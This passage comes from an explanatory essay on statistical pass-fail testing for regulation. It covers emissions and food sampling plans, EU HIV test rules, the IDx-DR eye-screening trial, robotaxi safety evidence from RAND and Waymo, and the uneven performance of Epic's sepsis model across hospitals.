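$s$ is the standard deviation between cars, measured on the logarithmic scale. After three cars, production passes if the score is above 3.327 and fails if it is below −4.724. Otherwise the authority tests a fourth car, and the pass mark becomes 3.261.

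Suppose the limit is 60 milligrams per kilometre, $s$ is 0.2, and the first three cars emit 50, 57 and 48. The score is 2.28, so the authority has to test another car, although all three were below the limit. If the fourth emits 46, the score rises to 3.61 and production passes.

The manufacturer supplies the value of $s$. If it had reported 0.1 instead of 0.2, the first three cars would have scored 4.57 and passed at once. An authority that doubts that figure can use a second method, which estimates the spread from the test cars.

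The plan is designed so that production nearly always passes even when 40% of the cars exceed the limit. This makes sense as a check on the typical car, because about half of all cars exceed the limit when the typical car is exactly at it. Air quality depends on total pollution, so a clean car can make up for a dirty one. An AI regulator could copy the method but not these percentages, because a correctly read prescription doesn't make up for a wrong dose given to someone else.

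The regulation has a simpler plan for cars already on the road, which counts how many exceed the limit. A model passes if none of the first three cars exceeds it, or only one of the first four. It can fail after five cars at the earliest, and only if all five exceed the limit. If 75% of a model's cars exceed the limit, the stated chance that it passes (the consumer's risk) is 15%. If half exceed it, the chance calculated from the regulation's table is about 78%. A separate rule covers cars that emit more than 1.5 times the limit.

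These plans have changed since. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R83* (2023) records a later version of the regulation that omits matters now covered by another one. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the EU has told a UN working party it uses a different pass rule for production checks. When the EU added on-road tests to its checks of cars in use, it adjusted the maximum sample size and the pass criteria to balance effective testing against the extra work, according to a recital on EUR-Lex. The error rates are therefore partly a compromise over workload, and they account only for bad luck in the choice of cars, not for manufacturers who cheat on the emissions test.

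### HIV tests: fixed sample numbers

For tests that detect HIV, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) sets sample numbers and pass marks. Sensitivity is the share of infected samples that a test detects, and specificity is the share of uninfected samples that it correctly reports as negative. These are the main requirements for tests that look for HIV antibodies:

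| Samples | Laboratory test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| HIV-1 positive | At least 400, all detected | At least 400, all detected |
| HIV-2 positive | At least 100, all detected | At least 100, all detected |
| Blood donors | At least 5,000, specificity of 99.5% or more | At least 1,000, specificity of 99% or more |
| Hospital patients | At least 200 | At least 200 |

The rule about detecting every infection requires a test to identify all "true positive" specimens, which the regulation defines as infected specimens that the test has classified correctly. Taken literally, any test meets this requirement. The Commission presumably meant that a test must identify every specimen known to be infected.

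The regulation doesn't mention a confidence level, but the sample numbers imply one. If a test detects all 500 infected samples, its true miss rate is below 0.6% at 95% confidence, assuming the samples are random. For HIV-2 alone, with 100 samples, the bound is 3%. The samples are not random, however, because manufacturers must include different stages of infection and rare subtypes of the virus. That probably makes the test harder to pass, but the 0.6% bound therefore doesn't apply to ordinary patients.

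The rule for false alarms is more lenient. A laboratory test can wrongly flag 25 of the 5,000 donors and still pass, although its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 0.7%. A test with a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the 0.5% limit, would pass about one time in five. To be 95% sure that the rate was below the limit, the Commission would have to allow at most 16 false alarms.

This difference suits blood screening because infected blood that passes the test can infect the patient who receives it, while a false alarm usually leads to a second test. The strict rule also makes approval harder for manufacturers, because a test that misses only one infected sample in 1,000 has a 39% chance of missing at least one of the 500.

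For home HIV tests, at least 200 people who know they have HIV and 400 who don't know their status must use the test themselves, so the results include users' mistakes. A regulator could test the prescription reader the same way, by counting the wrong doses that remain after pharmacists check its output.

The European Commission could write similar rules for AI. It adopted the HIV rules as "common specifications" because harmonised standards did not exist for some requirements. No such standards exist yet for AI accuracy, and the AI Act also allows common specifications. The Commission says manufacturers of diagnostic tests can depart from its specifications if they show that their alternative is at least as safe and effective. An AI company could likewise use a different statistical test if that test protected the public equally well.

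Industry will probably object to the sample numbers. MedTech Dive reported that the trade association MedTech Europe had called some of the required samples very hard to find, but the Commission kept those requirements.

### Packaged food: the benefit of the doubt for the packer

The European Union's *Council Directive 76/211/EEC* (1976) lets inspectors accept or reject a whole batch of packaged goods after checking a sample. WELMEC (2024), a European body for cooperation on legal measurement, confirms in its guidance that the directive still applies to packaged food.

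Suppose a factory fills 5,000 bags with 500 grams of pasta each. The directive treats a bag as defective if it contains less than 485 grams. Inspectors weigh 80 random bags and accept the batch on this check if no more than three are defective. They reject it if seven or more are. With four, five or six defective bags, they weigh another 80 and accept the batch if the two samples contain eight or fewer defective bags in total.

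The directive doesn't state this plan's error rates, but they can be calculated from the numbers. A batch with 2.5% defective bags passes about 98% of the time, one with 5% passes 65%, and one with 10% passes 4%.

National authorities can use other plans that work about as well. The directive compares plans by the defect rate at which a batch has a 10% chance of passing, which is about 8.7% for these large batches. Another plan is comparable if its rate is within 15% of that, or roughly 7.4% to 10%. *7 CFR Part 43*, a US rule on agricultural sampling, also sets the consumer's risk (the chance that a bad batch passes) at a nominal 10%. An AI law could likewise fix the protection the public gets and let laboratories choose the number of test cases.

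The directive allows weaker protection where testing is expensive. If inspectors have to open the packages, they check only 20 and allow one defective package. A batch with 8.7% defective packages then passes about 47% of the time instead of 10%. Testing AI can also be expensive, for example when several specialists have to agree on the right answer for each case, so regulators may be pressed to make similar concessions.

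In a second check, on average weight, inspectors assume that the batch contains enough and reject it only if the sample shows a shortage at the 99.5% level. With 50 bags and a standard deviation of 6 grams, the batch passes if the sample average is at least 497.7 grams. A batch whose true average is 498 grams is short, but it would still pass about six times in ten. The 99.5% confidence level therefore protects the packer, which seems reasonable when the average customer loses two grams of pasta but would be a poor model for software that doses patients.

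### Moving the pass limit inward

The directive moves the pass mark for the average weight from 500 to 497.7 grams, which gives the packer a margin. A guard band that protects the public moves the pass mark the other way, inside the legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished, describes a common rule that sets the width of this band at twice the measurement's standard uncertainty.

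For example, if the emissions limit is 60 and the standard uncertainty is 2, a car passes only if it measures 56 or less. If the possible true values follow a bell curve around the measurement, a car that measures exactly 56 has a 2.3% chance of really being over the limit, and a car that measures less has a smaller chance.

The margin makes it harder for cars that meet the limit to pass. A car that really emits 57 is within the limit, but it would measure above the pass mark of 56 about 69% of the time. A more precise instrument helps both regulators and carmakers. With an uncertainty of 0.5, the pass mark could be 59, and the same car would almost always pass.

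Some regulators keep the pass mark at the legal limit and require precise measurement instead. One rule that OIML describes for checking measuring instruments limits twice the standard uncertainty to a third of the permitted error. Under that rule, the prescription reader would have to be tested on about 3,560 cases for a 1% limit. A program that fails on 1.2% of uses would still pass about 13% of the time, compared with 24% in the test of 2,000 cases.

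### An eye-screening system that works without a doctor

The closest precedent for approving AI by statistical test is IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first medical AI the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor checking the images (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*).

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind this decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. The company locked the software before the trial began, so it couldn't adjust the system to the results. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

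Certified photographers also took more detailed pictures of each patient's eyes, and the trial used a specialist Wisconsin centre's grades of these pictures as the correct answers. To get enough cases, the trial included 319 people from a group with poorer blood sugar control. Of these, 32% had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the others. The researchers corrected the specificity for this selection.

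The trial's goals were fixed in advance, and the company had discussed them with the FDA. The results cover the 819 people who had both a grade and a usable AI result.

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Over 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Over 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The whole interval for specificity is above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity starts more than three percentage points below its goal of 85%. The system missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. If its true sensitivity had been exactly 85%, it would still have scored above 85% in about half of such trials. To show at 95% confidence that its true sensitivity was above 85%, the system would have had to miss no more than 21.

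The evidence was therefore weaker for sensitivity, which matters more for safety because a patient whose disease the system misses may not see a specialist in time. Abràmoff and colleagues call sensitivity a patient safety criterion.

Besides its 85% goal for sensitivity, the trial set a lower minimum that the system had to beat with statistical confidence. According to the trial report, the system would have met this minimum even if the AI had been wrong about all 40 people who lacked a completed grade. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 76.7%, so the minimum must have been below 76.7%. Quoting only the 85% goal makes the result sound more certain than it was.

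A stricter test would have been expensive. If the true sensitivity was 87.2%, the company would have needed about 1,560 people with the disease for an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity was above 85%. That is nearly eight times as many as it had, and finding them would have meant enrolling more than 6,000 people. The FDA also had good reasons to accept a less strict test. The system detected the disease in all 16 patients who had its most advanced form, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had found only 33% to 73% of cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye exams, so some people could have lost their sight if the FDA had rejected the system.

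Nearly half of the 73 people left out of the analysis had clouded lenses or lenses that the graders couldn't assess, compared with a tenth of those included. Black participants made up 47% of those left out and 28% of those included. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.001.

For 33 of the people left out, the AI reported that the images weren't good enough, and 10 of these people had the disease. A clinic can send such patients to a specialist, so they differ from patients who wrongly receive an all-clear. But if the trial had counted those 10 as missed cases, the measured sensitivity would have been 83%, below the goal.

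An almost identical version of the system had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset. A regulator relying on that result would have expected the system to miss three cases in 100, but it missed about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to more detailed reference pictures and less selective recruitment.

Developers have since run similar trials. The company tested an improved version with a handheld camera at eight clinics in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the FDA advised on the statistical tests and that the researchers registered them publicly about four weeks after enrolment began. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing system with more than 1,200 patients in total.

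### How most medical AI reaches the market

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market by an easier route, in which the maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA may ask for performance data, but no general rule sets a minimum number of patients or a confidence level.

The public often can't tell how well makers tested their AI-enabled medical devices. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 devices. Nearly half of the summaries didn't describe the study design, and only about a quarter gave the device's sensitivity. The makers may have sent the FDA more information, but hospitals choosing between products can't see it.

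Lee and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024 accounted for 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most involved devices with no reported testing on patients.

This pattern suggests that more testing before sale would have found some of the faults, but doesn't prove it. A trial like the one for IDx-DR can detect frequent wrong diagnoses but might not detect crashes after an update. A device in thousands of hospitals is also more likely to have its faults reported than one that few people use.

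### Which AI uses could have such a test

Regulators can set a pass mark for HIV tests or eye screening because assessors can find out the right answer in each case, count the mistakes, and agree on whom the product is for. Many AI systems meet these conditions. People can check the output of software that reads prescriptions, matches travellers to their passports or transcribes court hearings against the right answers, and its users can describe where they will use it.

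Hiring tools are harder to test because nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. An assessor could count how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but a tool could then score well by copying their prejudices. Credit scoring has the same problem, although a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its software rejects and see how many repay. An employer would find it much harder to do the same with rejected job applicants.

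Software that predicts crime also lacks a reliable reference answer, because police record more offences in places they patrol more often. A program that sends them back to the same streets may appear accurate even if it overlooks crime elsewhere. Examiners may disagree about the right grade for an essay, so a regulator could use the average grade from several examiners as the reference answer, much as the HIV rules require further tests when two devices give different results.

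General-purpose chatbots have no agreed population of uses from which to draw random test cases. The same model may write a poem, explain a contract and advise someone about chest pain, and the mix of uses can change within weeks. A regulator could still test a product that uses the model for one purpose, such as answering patients' questions about their prescriptions, if pharmacists could agree on which answers were wrong.

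Assessors can count some mistakes even where nobody can measure overall accuracy. An assessor could give a hiring tool 2,000 real applications twice, changing only the applicant's name the second time, and count how often its recommendation changes. A regulator could set a limit on that rate without deciding who the best candidate was.

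## Whether rare harms can be ruled out by testing

A regulator may accept a program that enters 1% of doses wrongly but will want to know how often it enters a fatal one. Suppose the limit for fatal doses is one in a million prescriptions. By the rule of three, a test without failures needs about $3/p$ cases to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$. The company would therefore have to test the program on about 3 million prescriptions without a fatal dose. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take one pharmacist 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

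The same rule applies to hours of use. If failures happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of no failures in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 5% when $\lambda t$ reaches 3.

### One death in ten million hours

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes such a limit. A footnote in Annex II gives "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10-7 fatalities per hour of operation", or one death in ten million hours. The figure comes from accident data on European buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, did not change that annex.

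The number is not binding. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's guidance, calls it "merely one example". Manufacturers set their own criterion and must show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar services, such as taxis for a robotaxi. They can count deaths per kilometre or per trip instead. The guidance also warns that the average includes careless drivers and older cars, so a manufacturer might need a stricter limit.

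The footnote doesn't give a confidence level. At 95% confidence, a manufacturer that relied on testing alone would need 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 34 years. One death would raise the requirement to 47 million hours. At 50%, 7 million hours without a death would be enough.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft engineers met this problem earlier. Showing that a system meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours, which Levy and Perl borrow for their braking example, would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not measure such reliability. They found that reliability growth models, which project how quickly failures become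 rarer as programmers fix faults, also required far too much testing.

Another possible shortcut is for separate teams to write two versions of the same program, so that one can take over if the other fails. Suppose each version fails once in 30,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 900 million hours. But if one failure in 100 has a shared cause, such as an instruction that both teams misread, they will fail together about once in 3 million hours. To confirm the lower rate by testing, engineers would have to watch for joint failures for billions of hours, which is the test they were trying to avoid. Butler and Finelli therefore didn't accept the assumption of independence.

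Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence. One of their calculations shows how little a clean record proves. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and a system then runs for $t$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another $s$ hours without one is

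$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of doing so for the next 1,000 hours, and only about a 1% chance for the next 100,000.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

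### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. The table gives this and other results, with the time 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take to cover each distance.

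| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

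Even the 11 billion miles is a little low, because Kalra and Paddock's formula uses only the random variation expected at the safer car's lower death rate. The NIST formula for sample size also uses the larger variation at the human rate, and gives about 13 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A company that started a 12-year test might have to beat a lower human death rate by the end.

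The distance required depends heavily on how much safer the car is than human drivers. The company needs 215 billion miles if the car is 5% safer, but about 580 million if it is 80% safer. Over the shorter distance, the company would pass if there were no more than two deaths, which would happen 87% of the time.

### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles in American cities with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the intervals account only for random variation in Waymo's own crash counts.

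| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison is less exact than Quartz (2026) suggested when it referred to drivers on "identical routes". For example, the traffic data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for driving at night, when crashes are more common.

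Another adjustment accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober driver in a new car.

Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash, rather than each crash. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human drivers' crashes per mile would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

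None of these problems could plausibly account for a fall from 58 serious crashes to three. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer serious injuries than the average human driver would on the same kind of streets, although it combines many versions of the software. The improvement is smaller for some kinds of crash. Front-to-rear collisions with injuries, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, fell by only 48%.

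Waymo counts deaths with serious injuries and doesn't publish a separate comparison for them, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. One death in Waymo's record would raise the distance needed for such a result from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles.

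Waymo also has not driven long enough to meet the European figure of 30 million hours. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, its cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours, less than half of that.

Waymo has looked for other evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software can avoid the mistakes people make, but a simulation of human crashes can't include mistakes that only the software would make.

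### Counting milder crashes

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so a company can measure its injury rate with far less driving. To draw a conclusion about deaths from that rate, it has to assume that the ratio of injuries to deaths is the same for its cars as for human drivers.

Waymo's figures show that the share of injury crashes that are serious or fatal can differ between human drivers and an AI system. Among human drivers, 58 of 1,024 injury crashes would be serious or fatal, or 5.7%. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious or fatal. Only three were, and the chance of three or fewer is less than 1% if Waymo's true share is 5.7%.

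The change was in the safe direction, perhaps because Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, but another system could change the ratio the other way. A car that brakes perfectly for everything it detects, but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, might have very few minor crashes and still kill people as often as human drivers do. Injury counts can therefore support a claim about deaths only if someone also examines the severity and causes of the crashes.

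### Simulating dangerous situations

Most hours of driving are uneventful, so a tester can save time by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in 10,000 hours of driving. Encountering this event 3,000 times on the road would take about 30 million hours, but a tester can simulate it 3,000 times instead. If the car passes every simulation without a death, the tester can be 95% sure that it would kill the child less than once in 1,000 such events, and therefore less than once in ten million hours of driving.

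When testers mix many situations, they have to correct for having made the dangerous ones more common than they really are. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the car fails in case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is how common that kind of case is on real roads, divided by how common it is in the test. If fog makes up half the test but only 0.1% of real driving, each failure in fog has a weight of 0.002. Ten such failures in 10,000 cases give an estimated failure rate of two in a million.

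This calculation assumes that the tester knows how common each situation is, that the simulated car fails when the real one would, and that no important situation is missing. If fog is three times as common as the tester thinks, its contribution to the estimate is a third of what it should be. If nobody thinks of a mattress falling off a lorry, the estimate omits that risk. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method for EU approval but warn that the results depend on an accurate and sufficiently complete description of the scenarios.

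They also suggest replaying whole recorded journeys with new software. This preserves the real mix of situations, but once the new software brakes earlier or changes lanes, the recording no longer shows how the other drivers would have reacted.

Their third method divides the failure rate into parts that testers can measure on the road. Suppose a car's camera misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 hours, and its radar misses one in 1,000 of the pedestrians it should detect. If the two are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in ten million hours. But if 1% of the camera's misses happen in heavy rain that also blinds the radar, the car misses a pedestrian about once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separately written programs. The method therefore needs evidence that the sensors don't fail for the same reasons.

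### Extrapolating from near misses

Even if a self-driving car never crashes during testing, testers can use its near misses to estimate how often it would crash. They might record the smallest gap between the car and a pedestrian each day, fit a curve to the smallest of these gaps, and calculate how often the gap would shrink to zero. This method comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods.

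The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is reasonable if a car sometimes brakes a little late, but not if it fails to detect a pedestrian at all, because that crash may happen without increasingly close misses beforehand. RoMA has a similar weakness when it extends a bell curve far beyond its data.

Jones, Tong and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may refuse every dangerous request in a small test and still answer a few dangerous ones among the billions of requests it receives from the public. They estimated each test request's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even when it was too small to detect by ordinary sampling. The highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern as they added requests, so they could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many requests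 as they had tested.

Such forecasts could help a regulator decide how many people may use a chatbot before the next review. They are reliable only if the public's requests resemble those in the test and the risk rises smoothly. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 requests would miss that phrase 99% of the time, and the probabilities it measured might then give no hint of it.

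### Starting from a cautious prior

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine a clean test record with earlier evidence without having to state a probability for every possible failure rate. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this car causes no more than one death in 100 million hours." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief is least favourable to the applicant.

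Call the assessor's initial probability $\theta$, the rate in that statement $G$ and the legal limit $L$. In the worst case, the good cars are all exactly at $G$ and the bad ones are only just above $L$, where they are hardest to detect. After $t$ hours without a death, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-Gt}}{\theta e^{-Gt} + (1-\theta)e^{-Lt}}$$

The table shows how many hours without a death the assessor needs before this probability reaches 95%, given a limit of one death in ten million hours and a goal ten times as strict.

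| Initial belief that the car meets the stricter goal | Hours needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 95% | None |

The ordinary test needs 30 million hours, so the method saves time only if the assessor is already fairly confident. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no driving, so the decision depends entirely on the initial belief. Unlike an ordinary confidence level, the 95% in this table is a probability that the car meets the limit.

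The assessor therefore needs good reasons for starting at 90%, such as a thorough analysis of the design or years of safe use of a very similar system. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". This is a reason to doubt anyone who is 90% sure of a rate of one death in 100 million hours before the car has driven far.

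A single death also reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, unless the assessor can add further evidence. This is because the least favourable prior then places the probability the assessor gave to a very low rate on a rate of zero, which the death has disproved.

### Releasing a few cars first

If testing before sale cannot provide enough hours, the rest have to come from real use. A regulator can limit how many people are at risk while the evidence accumulates. The EU, for example, caps registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle at 1,500 a year.

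Suppose a manufacturer registers 1,500 cars every January and each drives 3,000 hours a year. The cars would pass 30 million hours early in the fourth year, but would drive only 4.5 million in the first. If they were ten times as dangerous as the European figure, they would cause four to five deaths on average in that first year, with about a 1% chance of causing none. If they were three times as dangerous, the chance of a year without a death would be 26%. One year of driving is therefore enough to detect a very dangerous car, but not to reliably detect a moderately dangerous one.

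The cap also limits the harm only if the regulator raises it slowly. When a clean record is the only evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet a 50% chance of keeping that record clean through a second stage as long as the first. If the second stage is ten times as long, the chance is 9%.

The Commission has decided to lift the cap first for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. This is sensible because low speeds make a fatal crash less likely. The required tests are not statistical, though. In one, testers place a small object in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, and check that the car stops. Even if these were random cases, a car that passed all eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

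Staged release makes the public part of the experiment. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians it passes haven't agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability. They also want authorities to review safety rules on a fixed schedule and change them as they learn more. The EU already requires manufacturers to report serious crashes without delay and vehicle performance every year. Under the guidance, the yearly report should include total distance and operating time, which authorities need to calculate a crash rate.

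### The cost of waiting

Keeping self-driving cars off the road also carries a risk, because people go on dying in crashes with human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares 500 possible futures using a model that Kalra built with David Groves. In one, Americans could buy self-driving cars in 2020 that were 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars became about 90% safer by 2035 and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which saved 580,000 lives. An early start saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined, and in the near term in most of them.

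The researchers acknowledge that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. Kalra thinks the right time to deploy the vehicles is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles at the time, but RAND says this did not influence the report.

The argument is persuasive if the first cars are 10% safer. But by the NIST formula, a company would need about 55 billion miles of driving to show a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power. So the regulator would have to approve the cars without knowing whether they were slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

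After a limited release, a regulator can detect a dangerous system sooner by counting injury crashes than by counting deaths, because injury crashes are more common. Suppose a regulator allows 1,500 robotaxis, which together drive 60 million miles in a year. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, they would have about 226 injury crashes. If they were 20% more dangerous than human drivers, they would have about 271, and a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time. The regulator could then stop the release after one year instead of waiting for enough deaths to show the danger. It would still have to investigate every serious crash, because cars that caused few injury crashes could pass this test even if many of those crashes were fatal.

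## Whether a test result holds for other groups, places and versions

A 95% confidence level allows for bad luck in drawing the test cases, but not for drawing them from the wrong population. Suppose a company tests a program that reads prescriptions on 2,000 random prescriptions from French pharmacies and finds 12 failures. The upper confidence bound on the failure rate, 0.97%, applies only to French pharmacies. If Polish doctors write doses differently, the program could fail on 3% of prescriptions in Poland, and the company wouldn't find out by testing another 20,000 French ones. Researchers call this the problem of external validity.

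### A sepsis warning in new hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported how the model had performed in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

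The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays, and 88% of those alerts were false.

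The 95% interval for the Michigan result is 0.62 to 0.64, so chance explains very little of the gap between that result and Epic's. A larger test of the kind Epic ran would probably have produced the same misleading result.

The tests differed in their definition of sepsis as well as in the hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing records and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whose doctors were already treating them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that a locally trained model's results also varied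 substantially with the definition. A regulator has to define what counts as a failure, as well as the population, before testing starts.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally.

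| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 95% interval | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.92 to 0.93 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the sites differ far more than the narrow intervals suggest. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a stay. The Michigan and Oregon hospitals also treat more complicated patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a similar pattern for the first version, which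 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

A fifth health system that wants to know how well the model would work there has a sample of only four to learn from. If the four are random draws from a bell curve, their average AUC is 0.87 and their standard deviation is 0.046. The lower 95% limit for the next system is then

$$0.87 - 2.35 \times 0.046 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 0.75$$

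The multiplier 2.35 is large because four systems give a poor estimate of the spread. Testing more patients at the same four systems would hardly change this limit, but testing 20 systems with the same average and spread would raise it to about 0.79.

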